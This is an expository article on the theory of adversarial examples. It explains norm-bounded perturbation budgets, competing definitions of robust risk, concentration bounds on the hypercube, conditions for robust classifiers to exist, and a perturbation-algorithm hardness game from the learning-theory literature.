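# Norm-bounded adversaries and robustness balls in the theory of adversarial examples

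## Background: classification tasks, norm balls and oracles

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. An attacker adds a faint pattern to a picture of a cat, and a neural network labels it a truck, although a person still sees the same cat. Engineers had met the problem earlier in spam filters and malware detectors, where spammers and malware authors had an obvious reason to look for small changes that would evade detection.

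A theorem about adversarial examples must specify how far the input may move and how the new input is chosen. Theorists usually limit the movement by choosing a distance function and a maximum distance ε. Some results consider the worst point within that distance, while others consider an algorithm that must find a bad point with limited time and information. Both kinds of result use terms from learning theory, geometry and cryptography.

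### Classification tasks and learning from examples

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, work with a very plain kind of task. It consists of two probability distributions over inputs, $D_0$ and $D_1$, one for each class. Someone draws an input $x$ from one of them, and a classifier $R$, a function with output 0 or 1, must identify which one. The ordinary error on class $b$ is the probability of a wrong answer,

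$$\Pr_{x \leftarrow D_b}[R(x) \neq b],$$

where the arrow means that $x$ is a random draw from $D_b$. Nobody tampers with the input at this stage.

Suppose $D_0$ and $D_1$ are normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means −1 and +1, respectively. The best classifier outputs 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. It still errs on about 16% of inputs because the two distributions overlap. Many papers instead start from a single distribution over inputs and a true labelling function $f$. This describes the same kind of task, except that $D_0$ and $D_1$, the parts of the distribution that $f$ labels 0 and 1, cannot overlap.

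A learner does not know $D_0$ and $D_1$ and has to work from random examples. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, therefore define a learning problem as a family of pairs $(D_0, D_1)$. The learner receives $n$ independent examples from each distribution in one pair, outputs a classifier, and has to succeed whichever pair the examples come from. If the family had only one pair, a programmer could write the right classifier into the learner in advance, and the learner would not need the examples.

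The standard account of such learning is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. The learner must, with high probability over the draw of the examples, output a classifier with small error. In the simplest case the right classifier is one of $N$ candidates. A candidate with error above $\delta$ agrees with all $n$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\delta)^n \le e^{-\delta n}$, so the chance that any such candidate does so is at most $N e^{-\delta n}$. About $(\ln N + \ln(1/\eta))/\delta$ examples are enough to bring that chance below $\eta$. For a million candidates, an error of 1% and a confidence of 99%, this is roughly 1,850 examples. The formula doesn't cover computing time. Checking the candidates one by one may still take impractically long, and much of the theory of robust learning concerns this gap between the examples needed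 and the computing time needed. Bubeck and colleagues treat PAC learning as the special case of robust learning in which the budget is zero.

### Norms, Hamming distance and balls

Write an input as a list of $d$ numbers and the change to it as another list, $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$. A norm is a way of giving that change a size. The two that dominate the literature are the infinity norm, which is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate, and the Euclidean norm, which is ordinary length:

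$$\|z\|_\infty = \max_i |z_i|, \qquad \|z\|_2 = \sqrt{z_1^2 + \dots + z_d^2}.$$

The Hamming distance between two strings of symbols is the number of positions in which they differ. For example, 10110 and 10011 are at Hamming distance 2. Degwekar and colleagues use this distance for most of their constructions, whose inputs are bit strings. The infinity norm would be useless there because two different bit strings are always at infinity distance exactly 1, so a budget below 1 allows no change and a budget of 1 allows every change.

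The ball $B(x, \varepsilon)$ is the set of all points within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. In the infinity norm it is a cube with half-width $\varepsilon$, and in the Euclidean norm it is round. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025), a study of how many parameters a network needs to fit a data set robustly, covers all p-norms, $(\sum_i |z_i|^p)^{1/p}$ for $p \geq 1$, with the Euclidean norm at $p = 2$ and the infinity norm as the limit when $p$ grows. It calls the ball around a training point a robustness ball if the network has to keep that point's label throughout the ball. The radius is half the smallest distance between two training points with different labels, multiplied by a ratio below 1. If the radius were more than that half-distance, two balls with different labels would overlap, and no classifier could be right on both.

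Two inequalities link the norms in dimension $d$:

$$\|z\|_\infty \le \|z\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|z\|_\infty.$$

The left inequality holds because the square of the largest coordinate is one of the terms under the root, and the right one holds because each of the $d$ terms is at most that square. The left is an equality when only one coordinate changes, and the right is an equality when every coordinate changes by the same size. So the Euclidean ball of radius $\varepsilon$ sits inside the cube of half-width $\varepsilon$, which sits inside the Euclidean ball of radius $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is only about 1.4 for points in the plane, but it is large for images.

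### What the usual budgets allow

Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $d = 3072$ and $\sqrt{d} \approx 55.4$. Researchers scale the colour values to between 0 and 1, so one step in an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, with CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 in the infinity norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm.

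Those numbers are still the convention. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use both as the reference budgets for CIFAR-10, and use 4/255 and 3.0 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call 8/255 in the infinity norm the most common case for CIFAR.

The two budgets allow quite different changes to the same image:

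| Change to a 32 × 32 colour image | Infinity norm | Euclidean norm | Inside the cube (8/255)? | Inside the Euclidean ball (0.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | yes | no |
| 254 values by 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| Every value by 2/255 | 0.008 | 0.43 | yes | yes |
| Every value by 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.54 | no | no |

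The corners of the cube lie at Euclidean distance $55.4 \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$ from the centre, well outside the Euclidean ball. Within the Euclidean ball, an attacker can change one colour value by 0.5 if all the others stay fixed, about 16 times as much as the cube permits. Neither set therefore contains the other, although the cube's volume is larger by nearly 700 orders of magnitude. A random point in the cube is about 1.0 away from the centre, twice the radius of the Euclidean ball.

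A guarantee in one norm therefore gives only a weak guarantee in the other. A classifier that is right on the whole Euclidean ball of radius 0.5 is also right on the cube inside that ball, whose half-width is $0.5/55.4 \approx 0.009$, a little over 2/255. A classifier that is right on the cube of half-width 8/255 is guaranteed to be right on Euclidean balls only up to radius 8/255, or about 0.031. Which classifiers do well in each norm, however, depends on the data. Both budgets are small on the scale of the image space. Salvatore and colleagues give $d/6 = 512$ as the expected squared distance between two images of pure random noise, which puts them about 22.6 apart.

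The exact values are only conventions, and Scionis and colleagues object to testing at a single budget. They computed how the share of images a classifier labels correctly under attack falls as the budget grows, and found that the curves of different classifiers can cross. They ranked 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers with AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks, and 17 moved by at least five places in the ranking under the Euclidean norm as the budget varied.

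### Where norm budgets came from

Norm budgets come from work on image classifiers between 2013 and 2017. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that for most images they could find a change invisible to a person that altered the output of a good neural network. They searched for changes of small Euclidean norm. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a fast attack that shifts every colour value up or down by the same small amount, which made the infinity norm the natural measure. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained networks against the worst change they could find inside a cube, with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. All three groups wanted a set of images that a person would label the same way as the original, but they had no formula for human perception. A small ball was a workable substitute because anyone can compute whether an image lies in it, and the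 true label should not change if the budget is small enough. Croce and colleagues give label preservation as the criterion behind their thresholds. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, similarly defends the norm ball as making the attacker's power explicit and reproducible, but says it is not a full theory of perceptual similarity.

Small norm-bounded changes preserve an image's class, but so do some larger ones. Brightening a whole photograph of a cat by a tenth of the pixel range (the last row of the table) far exceeds both budgets, yet the cat is still easy to recognise. Croce and colleagues therefore call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, and they list attempts to do better, including budgets for shifting an image or changing its colours.

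### Oracles and efficient algorithms

An oracle is a device that answers one kind of question in a single step. An algorithm can query it but cannot inspect how it works. To an outsider, a website that labels any uploaded photograph is an oracle for its classifier.

Each call to the sampling oracle returns a fresh random example from $D_0$ or $D_1$, whichever the caller requests. A training set of a thousand pictures therefore corresponds to a thousand calls. Degwekar and colleagues write $A^{D_0,D_1}$ for an algorithm $A$ that may call the oracle at any time, and they give the same access to the algorithms that alter inputs.

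Bubeck and colleagues study learners that use a statistical-query oracle, which is weaker than the sampling oracle because it returns only averages. The learner chooses a function of a labelled example with values between 0 and 1, and the oracle returns the function's mean over the distribution, to within a tolerance $\tau$. A learner with samples can simulate this oracle. Answering $T$ queries at tolerance $\tau$ takes roughly $T/\tau^2$ examples, so a hundred queries at tolerance 0.01 take about a million. But averages cannot always replace samples. If the examples are bit strings that all satisfy some hidden system of linear equations, a learner with the strings can recover the system by Gaussian elimination, while averages may reveal almost nothing about it. In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues wrote that hidden linear structure of this kind was the only known case where a fast algorithm solves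 a problem that needs exponentially many statistical queries.

"Efficient" means that the running time is at most a polynomial in the input length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. For example, searching every bit string within Hamming distance $c$ of a given one takes polynomial time if $c$ is fixed, because there are about $n^c$ strings to try. With $n = 1000$ and $c = 2$, there are 500,501. If $c$ grows in proportion to $n$, the search becomes infeasible. With $n = 1000$ and $c = 100$, there are more than $10^{139}$ strings. The definition is coarse, and Degwekar and colleagues warn that they use polynomial time as a proxy. An efficient algorithm can call the sampling oracle only polynomially many times, since each call takes at least one step.

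A probability is negligible if, as $n$ grows, it eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. The chance of guessing a random $n$-bit password in one try, $2^{-n}$, is negligible, whereas $1/n^{10}$ is not. If each attempt has a negligible chance of success, an efficient algorithm that repeats the attempt still has only a negligible chance of ever succeeding.

Two distributions $X$ and $Y$ (strictly, two sequences of them, one for each $n$) are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient algorithm $A$ with output 0 or 1 behaves almost the same on both:

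$$\bigl|\Pr_{x \leftarrow X}[A(x) = 1] - \Pr_{y \leftarrow Y}[A(y) = 1]\bigr| \text{ is negligible}.$$

The usual example is a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a random string of $n$ bits into $2n$ bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from $2n$ truly random ones. Let $D_0$ be the distribution of the generator's outputs and $D_1$ the uniform distribution on strings of $2n$ bits. The generator has at most $2^n$ distinct outputs, so a classifier with unlimited time could list them all and answer 0 for strings on the list and 1 for all others. It would make no errors on the generator's outputs and would misclassify at most a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the uniform strings. No efficient classifier can beat random guessing by more than a negligible amount. Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. Cryptographers derive them from the assumption that there are one-way functions,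 which are easy to compute and hard to invert.

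## When a classifier counts as robust inside a ball

A classifier can be right on an input and wrong on a point very close to it. Definitions of robustness therefore count an input as a success only if the classifier gives the right answer at every point of the ball around it, and they limit the probability that a random input fails. The right answer can be defined in more than one way at points of the ball other than the original input.

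### The same definition in three notations

Degwekar and colleagues call a classifier $R$ ε-robust for the task $(D_0, D_1)$ if, for both classes $b$,

$$\Pr_{x \leftarrow D_b}\bigl[R(x') = b \text{ for all } x' \in B(x, \varepsilon)\bigr] \geq 0.99.$$

The words "for all" are inside the probability, so once $x$ is drawn, $R$ must be right on every point of the ball around that $x$. The worst point can therefore lie in a different direction for each input. The condition applies to each class separately, so a classifier that always answers 1 fails it, however rare class 0 may be in practice. 0.99 is just a convenient large constant, and the definition does not limit the running time of $R$.

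Bubeck and colleagues leave the failure rate open. They define a loss that equals 1 if the ball contains a wrong point and 0 if it does not,

$$\ell_\varepsilon(R, x, b) = \mathbb{1}\{\text{there is } z \text{ with } \|z\| \leq \varepsilon \text{ and } R(x+z) \neq b\},$$

and call $R$ $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-robust if the mean of this loss over $D_b$ is at most $\delta$ for both classes. The mean of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. An ε-robust classifier is therefore the same thing as an $(\varepsilon, 0.01)$-robust one.

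Papers on neural networks usually write robust error as the expectation of a worst case. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, give the standard formula

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|z\| \leq \varepsilon} \phi\bigl(R(x+z), y\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $y$ is the class of $x$ and $\phi$ is a loss function. If $\phi$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the maximum is the loss of Bubeck and colleagues again, and the expectation is the probability that a random input has a wrong point in its ball. Training algorithms need a smooth $\phi$ that they can differentiate, and the expectation is then no longer a probability.

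The expectation averages over the classes, so a low robust error doesn't guarantee an equally low failure rate on each class. Suppose the two classes are equally common. An ε-robust classifier then has robust error at most 0.01, but a robust error of 0.01 only guarantees a failure rate of at most 0.02 on each class, because all the failures may fall in one of them. The guarantee is weaker for unbalanced tasks. If class 1 makes up 5% of the inputs, a classifier can fail on every one of them and still have a robust error of 0.05.

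All three notations also leave out how much of the ball is misclassified. Take a CIFAR-10 image at Euclidean distance 0.1 from a flat boundary between two answers, with the usual budget of 0.5. A random point in the ball lands on the wrong side with probability below $10^{-27}$, yet the image counts as a complete failure. Wang and colleagues propose a separate measure for cases with random noise and no attacker, such as medical imaging with imperfect scanners. It replaces the maximum with an average over random changes. They prefer a network that withstands 95% of the random changes overall to one that is right on the whole ball for 80% of the images but often fails under noise on the rest. The theorems on adversarial examples are about the maximum.

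### Three meanings of an error

The formulas above compare the answer at the perturbed point $x'$ with the class of the original $x$. Other papers compare it with something else. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use into three. If $f$ is the true labelling function, the corresponding risks are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{error region:} \quad & \Pr_x\bigl[\exists\, x' \in B(x,\varepsilon) : R(x') \neq f(x')\bigr],\\
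\text{corrupted instance:} \quad & \Pr_x\bigl[\exists\, x' \in B(x,\varepsilon) : R(x') \neq f(x)\bigr],\\
\text{prediction change:} \quad & \Pr_x\bigl[\exists\, x' \in B(x,\varepsilon) : R(x') \neq R(x)\bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, calls error-region robustness "exact-in-the-ball" and corrupted-instance robustness "constant-in-the-ball". The second name fits because every $x$ lies in its own ball, so the classifier has to label $x$ correctly and give that same label everywhere else in the ball.

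The three differ even on a one-dimensional task. Let $x$ be uniform on $[-1, 1]$, let the true class be 1 if $x$ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, and let $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The perfect classifier $R = f$ makes no errors, so its error-region risk is 0, but its corrupted-instance risk is 0.1. For example, an input at 0.03 belongs to class 1, but an attacker can move it to −0.02, where $R$ correctly answers 0, which differs from the original class. An attacker can do the same to every input within 0.1 of zero, and these inputs make up a tenth of the interval. The other rows of the table come from the same kind of calculation.

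| Classifier | Ordinary error | Error region | Corrupted instance | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if $x \geq 0$ (perfect) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 if $x \geq 0.05$ | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 if $x < 0$ (always wrong) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Prediction-change risk does not depend on the true labels. A classifier that is wrong on every input scores as well as one that is right on every input. Wang and colleagues object to the measure because a trivial network that always makes the same prediction gets a perfect score. The measure is useful only alongside a separate requirement on accuracy.

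The corrupted-instance column is odd in a different way, because the perfect classifier ties with one whose threshold is off by 0.05. Every threshold between −0.1 and 0.1 has a risk of exactly 0.1, and no classifier of any kind has a lower risk. This is because each $x$ in $[0, 0.2)$ can be paired with $x - 0.2$, which belongs to the other class, and the point $x - 0.1$ lies in both of their balls. Whatever label $R$ gives that point is wrong for one of the two inputs. So at least half of the inputs between −0.2 and 0.2, or a tenth of all inputs, must fail.

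Diochnos and colleagues looked for such gaps in the output of a textbook learning algorithm rather than in hand-picked classifiers. Their inputs are strings of 100 random bits, and the true class is 1 if certain bits, say 20 of them, all equal 1. The algorithm, FIND-S, starts from the rule "all 100 bits equal 1" and drops a bit from the rule whenever a training example from class 1 has a 0 there. Only about one string in a million belongs to class 1, so the 7,232 training examples almost never include one, and FIND-S keeps its initial rule. The rule's ordinary error is tiny because it almost always outputs 0 and nearly all strings belong to class 0.

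Diochnos and colleagues then estimated how many bits an attacker has to flip on average. To change the rule's answer, the attacker must turn every 0 into a 1, which takes about 50 flips. Setting only the 20 relevant bits to 1 takes about 10 flips and causes a mistake, because the true class is then 1 and the rule still answers 0. The rule's robustness is therefore about 50 bits if one counts changes of prediction or departures from the original class, and about 10 bits if one counts actual mistakes, with the larger figure due entirely to the rule being too strict.

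### When the meanings agree

If the true class stays the same throughout $B(x, \varepsilon)$, then $f(x') = f(x)$ for every point $x'$ that the attacker can reach, so the error-region and corrupted-instance conditions are identical at $x$. If $R$ is also right at $x$, the prediction-change condition is the same too. The error-region and corrupted-instance risks therefore differ by at most the probability that a random input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a point of the other class. Corrupted-instance risk and prediction-change risk differ by at most the ordinary error. In the table, the perfect classifier attains the first bound, with a gap of 0.1, and the constant classifier attains the second, with a gap of 0.5.

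Degwekar and colleagues use two of the meanings in one paper. In their introduction, they aim to minimise the probability that some $Y$ in the ball has $h(Y) \neq f(Y)$, where $h$ is the classifier. This is error-region risk. Their formal definition, which has the constant 0.99, compares $R(x')$ with the class $b$ of the original input, which is the corrupted-instance meaning. Bubeck and colleagues make the same switch between their introduction and their definitions. In a footnote, they also mention a stricter notion of adversarial example, used in some papers, in which the move must leave the true class unchanged. On the one-dimensional task, this notion gives the perfect classifier a risk of 0 and the constant classifier a risk of 0.5. It is perhaps the closest to what most people have in mind.

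For the bit-string tasks that Degwekar and colleagues construct, switching between the two meanings does no harm. The possible inputs are a sparse set of strings, and a perturbed string is usually not one of them. It then has no true class, so the error-region formula is undefined until we extend $f$ to it. The natural extension gives each string the class of the possible inputs within distance ε. If no string is within distance ε of inputs from both classes, the extension is consistent and the two meanings coincide. Overlapping distributions, such as two normal distributions on the same line, have no true labelling function, so only the comparison with $b$ makes sense as it stands.

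Wang and colleagues adopt the corrupted-instance meaning for a practical reason. They point out that error-region risk is usually impossible to measure, because nobody has labels for the perturbed points. The substitution is safe as long as the budget is too small to change the true class. But Gourdeau, who works with the error-region meaning, notes that if the ball grows until it covers the whole space, a constant function has the lowest corrupted-instance risk, while the true labelling function has the lowest error-region risk. Choosing a classifier for its stability under the corrupted-instance meaning can therefore reduce accuracy.

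### The hypercube theorem

Diochnos and colleagues used the error-region meaning to prove a limit on the robustness of any classifier that is not almost perfect. Their inputs are drawn uniformly from the hypercube $\{0,1\}^n$, the set of $n$-bit strings, and they measure distance by Hamming distance. Suppose $R$ errs on 1% of the strings. Then an attacker who may flip $1.52\sqrt{n}$ bits can change at least half of all strings into ones on which $R$ errs, and with $3.04\sqrt{n}$ flips the share rises to 99%. These bounds hold for every $n$. For large $n$, the constants fall to about 1.17 and 2.34. With strings of 10,000 bits, 117 flips, little more than 1% of the string, therefore raise the risk from 0.01 to 0.5.

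The proof turns a question about classifiers into one about how sets grow. Let $E$ be the error region, the set of strings on which $R$ and $f$ differ. An attacker with $r$ flips succeeds on exactly the strings within distance $r$ of $E$, so the risk is the size of this larger set. The proof must then show that no set of a given size can grow slowly as $r$ increases.

Isoperimetric inequalities answer questions of this kind. The best-known one states that a disc has the shortest boundary of all plane figures with the same area. On the hypercube, Hamming balls take the place of discs. Lawrence Harper proved in 1966 that they grow least among all sets of the same size. It is therefore enough to consider the case where $E$ is a Hamming ball, such as the set of strings with at most $k$ ones. The number of ones in a random string has mean $n/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n}/2$. By the normal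 approximation, the ball holds 1% of the strings when $k$ is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at about $n/2 - 1.16\sqrt{n}$. Each permitted flip raises the limit on the number of ones by 1, so after $1.16\sqrt{n}$ flips the limit is $n/2$ and the enlarged ball covers half the cube. Any other error region of the same size grows at least as fast.

The constant for all $n$ comes from a cruder estimate, Hoeffding's inequality, by which at most a fraction $e^{-2t^2/n}$ of strings have $n/2 - t$ ones or fewer. If one sets this fraction equal to the initial error $\mu$, the number of flips needed to reach a risk of one half is

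$$r = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, n \ln(1/\mu)}.$$

The attacker's budget depends very weakly on $\mu$. Reducing the classifier's error rate from one string in a hundred to one in a million raises the budget only from $1.52\sqrt{n}$ to $2.63\sqrt{n}$.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every space in which almost all points are close to any large set, without needing the exact shape of the slowest-growing set. They write $\alpha(b)$ for the largest share of the space that can lie farther than $b$ from a set containing at least half of it. If the ordinary error exceeds $\alpha(b)$, a budget of $b$ raises the error-region risk above one half. To see why, suppose the points within $b$ of the error region $E$ made up at most half of the space. The remaining points, $S$, would then make up at least half, so at most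 a share $\alpha(b)$ of the space would lie farther than $b$ from $S$. Since $E$ is larger than $\alpha(b)$, some point of $E$ would lie within $b$ of a point of $S$, which is impossible because every point of $S$ is farther than $b$ from $E$.

This covers points on a high-dimensional sphere, normal distributions, and any input with $n$ independent coordinates under Hamming distance, although the constant is worse. For independent coordinates, the inequality that Mahloujifar and colleagues use gives about $2.3\sqrt{n}$ changes for the step from 0.01 to 0.5.

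The theorem depends on the error-region meaning. Suppose the true class is 1 on a Hamming ball containing 1% of the strings and 0 elsewhere, and $R$ always outputs 0. The error-region risk rises past 0.5 as the budget grows. Because the output never changes, the corrupted-instance risk stays at 0.01 for every budget and the prediction-change risk is 0. An attacker who reaches the error region by flipping 117 bits of a 10,000-bit string has also changed the string's true class. Whether the result counts as an adversarial example is debatable, and under the stricter notion in the footnote of Bubeck and colleagues it doesn't.

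Mahloujifar and colleagues prove a version for prediction change, but only for classifiers that are not almost constant. If $R$ gives each answer on half of the cube, 99% of the strings are within about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ flips of each half, so at least 98% are that close to a change of answer.

The theorems in both papers show that a bad point exists near most inputs, but they do not give an efficient way to find it. Studying that problem requires treating the adversary as an algorithm. The theorems also apply only to particular distributions, and Diochnos and colleagues say that photographs are not among them. Whether natural images are concentrated in this sense is an empirical question that Mahloujifar and colleagues left open.

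### When an ε-robust classifier can exist

By the same argument, a perfect classifier for a balanced labelling of the hypercube has corrupted-instance risk at least 0.98 when the adversary can flip about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits. The risk is this high because almost every string is within that distance of a string of the other class, and no classifier can be right everywhere in both strings' balls, since the balls overlap.

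Suppose $R$ is ε-robust, and let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be the sets of inputs from classes 0 and 1 for which $R$ correctly classifies every point in the surrounding ε-ball. Each set has probability at least 0.99 under its class's distribution. As with the robustness balls around training points, a ball around a point of $S_0$ cannot overlap a ball around a point of $S_1$. Every point of $S_0$ is therefore more than $2\varepsilon$ from every point of $S_1$, since otherwise the midpoint between them would lie in both balls.

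The converse also holds. Suppose such sets exist, and let $R$ answer 0 at every point within ε of $S_0$ and 1 everywhere else. By construction, $R$ is right on the balls around $S_0$. If $R$ were wrong at a point in the ball around some $x_1$ in $S_1$, that point would be within ε of both $x_1$ and some point of $S_0$. These two would then be at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, which contradicts the separation of $S_0$ and $S_1$. An ε-robust classifier therefore exists exactly when one can discard at most 1% of each class and leave the remainders more than $2\varepsilon$ apart.

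The discarded 1% matters because it allows some overlapping classes to have an ε-robust classifier. Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means −3 and +3 overlap everywhere, since each gives some probability to every interval of the line. The classifier with its threshold at 0 is still ε-robust for every budget up to about 0.67, because 99% of the draws from the upper distribution exceed 0.67 and the lower distribution is its mirror image. With means of −1 and +1, no classifier is ε-robust even for a budget of 0, because the best ordinary error is 16%. For classes that overlap this much, we can still ask for the lowest attainable robust error. The uniform task on $[-1, 1]$ lies in between. Its classes touch at 0, and discarding 1% of each opens a gap of 0.02, so an ε-robust classifier exists only for budgets up to about 0.01, a tenth of the budget used above.

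For bit strings and a budget of $c$ flips, by the same reasoning, strings of different classes must differ in at least $2c + 1$ places. If they differ in $2c$ or fewer, changing half of the differing bits gives a string within $c$ flips of both. This is also the condition under which a code can correct $c$ errors. Degwekar and colleagues build on this by encoding their inputs with error-correcting codes so that a robust classifier exists.

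For photographs, the condition is plausible at the usual budgets. At a budget of 8/255 in the infinity norm, any two images from different classes must differ by more than 16/255 in at least one colour value, apart from a small share of the images. Gourdeau judges that a margin between classes generally holds for CIFAR, where boats and dogs look nothing alike. The assumption is less safe for MNIST's handwritten digits, because some need only a little extra ink to become an eight, and some could be read as either a one or a seven.

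The existence of a robust classifier is a weak property, however. The proof defines $R$ by its distance from $S_0$, and nothing guarantees that anyone can compute that distance quickly or learn $S_0$ from examples. Bubeck and colleagues call a family of tasks robustly feasible if every pair $(D_0, D_1)$ in it has an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-robust classifier, which may differ between pairs, and treat learning as a further problem. Under the error-region meaning, a robust classifier always exists, because $R = f$ has risk 0. The only difficulty is then learning $f$ accurately enough near the inputs.

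### Boundary points, valid inputs and bit strings

The condition "more than $2\varepsilon$" assumes closed balls, which include the points at distance exactly $\varepsilon$. For open balls, which exclude those points, a distance of exactly $2\varepsilon$ is enough. Suppose all of class 0 is at the point 0, all of class 1 is at the point 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The closed balls share the point 0.5, so no robust classifier exists, but the open balls do not overlap, and a threshold at 0.5 is perfectly robust.

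The choice between open and closed balls rarely affects the risk when the distribution is continuous, because the inputs for which it matters usually have probability 0. All the figures in the table for the uniform task are the same for open balls. The choice can matter when inputs are discrete. For an 8-bit image, a closed ball of radius 8/255 lets an attacker shift each colour value by up to eight steps, while an open ball allows at most seven.

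The definition of error-region risk that Mahloujifar and colleagues use has a related ambiguity. They write the risk both as the probability that the closed ball around $x$ contains a point of $E$ and as the probability that the distance from $x$ to $E$ is at most the budget. Suppose $E$ consists of the numbers below 0 and the budget is 0.1. The input 0.1 is at distance exactly 0.1 from $E$, because negative numbers come arbitrarily close to 0, but its ball stops at 0 and contains no negative number. The two forms differ only at this input, so they give the same risk under a uniform distribution but different risks under a distribution that puts half its weight there.

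Real inputs also have a valid range, and a ball around an image with very dark or very bright parts extends beyond it. Attack implementations normally clip the result to this range, so the true perturbation set is the part of the ball inside $[0,1]^d$. For a completely black CIFAR-10 image under the infinity norm, this part is one corner of the ball, with a fraction $2^{-3072}$ of the ball's volume. A classifier that is robust on the full ball is also robust on the clipped one, but a classifier that is robust on the clipped ball can fail on the full one. For example, a classifier for the uniform task could answer 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 above 1. Without clipping, every input above 0.9 counts as a failure, and the corrupted-instance risk rises from 0.1 to 0.15. The error-region risk is then undefined, because points above 1 have no true class.

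Clipping does not change the separation condition. The midpoint between two valid images is also a valid image, so classes that were too close remain too close after clipping.

On bit strings this last argument breaks down, because the midpoint of two strings is generally not a string. The infinity norm on $\{0,1\}^n$, which puts any two different strings at distance 1, is the extreme case, and each of the three risks takes a degenerate form:

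| Budget | Points in the ball | Error region | Corrupted instance | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | only $x$ | the ordinary error | the ordinary error | 0 |
| 1 or more | all $2^n$ strings | 0 if $R = f$ on every string, otherwise 1 | the ordinary error if $R$ is constant, otherwise 1 | 0 if $R$ is constant, otherwise 1 |

Any accurate classifier is therefore ε-robust for a budget below 1. With a budget of 1, no classifier is ε-robust, since a constant classifier fails on every input of one class and any other classifier fails on every input of both. The $2\varepsilon$ rule gives the wrong answer here as well. With a budget of 0.6, all strings are less than 1.2 apart, but no two balls overlap, and robust classification is as easy as ordinary classification. The general condition is that balls around inputs of different classes must not overlap. In a space with midpoints,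 this means that inputs of different classes must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart.

Letting the attacker use fractional values between 0 and 1 restores the midpoints, but only moves the jump to a budget of 0.5. Below that budget, a classifier can recover the original string by rounding each coordinate to the nearest bit. At 0.5, the point whose coordinates all equal one half lies in the ball of every string.

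## The perturbation algorithm with a sampling oracle

An adversarial example in the ball is a threat only if someone can find it. Degwekar and colleagues therefore define hardness in terms of an efficient perturbation algorithm P, which takes an input and outputs a nearby one. P can call the sampling oracle but is given no information about the classifier it will be used against.

### The definition as a game

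Their Definition 4.5 covers two kinds of hardness. The part on classifiers that are hard to learn describes this experiment:

1. Someone fixes the perturbation algorithm P.
2. A sampler draws a classification task $(D_0, D_1)$ from a family of tasks.
3. An efficient learner calls the sampling oracle for this task and outputs an efficient classifier R.
4. A fair coin picks the class $b$, and the oracle returns a random input $x$ from $D_b$.
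5. P receives $x$, may call the sampling oracle itself, and outputs $\tilde{x}$.
6. R receives $\tilde{x}$ and nothing else, and succeeds if it answers $b$.

A robust classifier is hard to learn if there is a P such that, for every efficient learner,

$$\Pr[R(\tilde{x}) = b] \leq \tfrac{1}{2} + \text{a negligible amount}.$$

The probability is taken over the whole experiment, including the draw of the task, the learner's examples, and P's random choices. P does not receive $b$, R, or the learner's examples.

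The coin in step 4 is necessary because a classifier that always answers 1 is right on every input of class 1, so no P can limit its success rate to one half on each class separately. With the coin, this classifier succeeds exactly half the time. Degwekar and colleagues omit the coin from the condition in their informal overview, so the reader has to average over the two classes.

One half is also the lowest success rate that a single P can impose on all classifiers. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the probabilities that R answers 1 on a perturbed input from class 0 and from class 1. Then

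$$\Pr[R(\tilde{x}) = b] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 - p_0).$$

If some R had a success rate well below one half, reversing its answers would give a classifier with a success rate well above one half. A P that satisfies the definition therefore makes $p_0$ and $p_1$ almost equal for every R, so the perturbed versions of $D_0$ and $D_1$ are computationally indistinguishable. A P designed against one particular R can push that R's success rate down to 0.

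Because P is fixed before the learner is chosen, "every efficient learner" includes learners that contain a copy of P. Such a learner can run P on its own examples and train on the results, much as Madry and colleagues trained networks on attacked images. If the task is hard in this sense, even that learner ends up guessing. In their proofs, Degwekar and colleagues let a single algorithm receive $\tilde{x}$ and then call the sampling oracle. This gives the defender no real advantage over the game above, since a learner can store its examples inside R and have R do all the computation.

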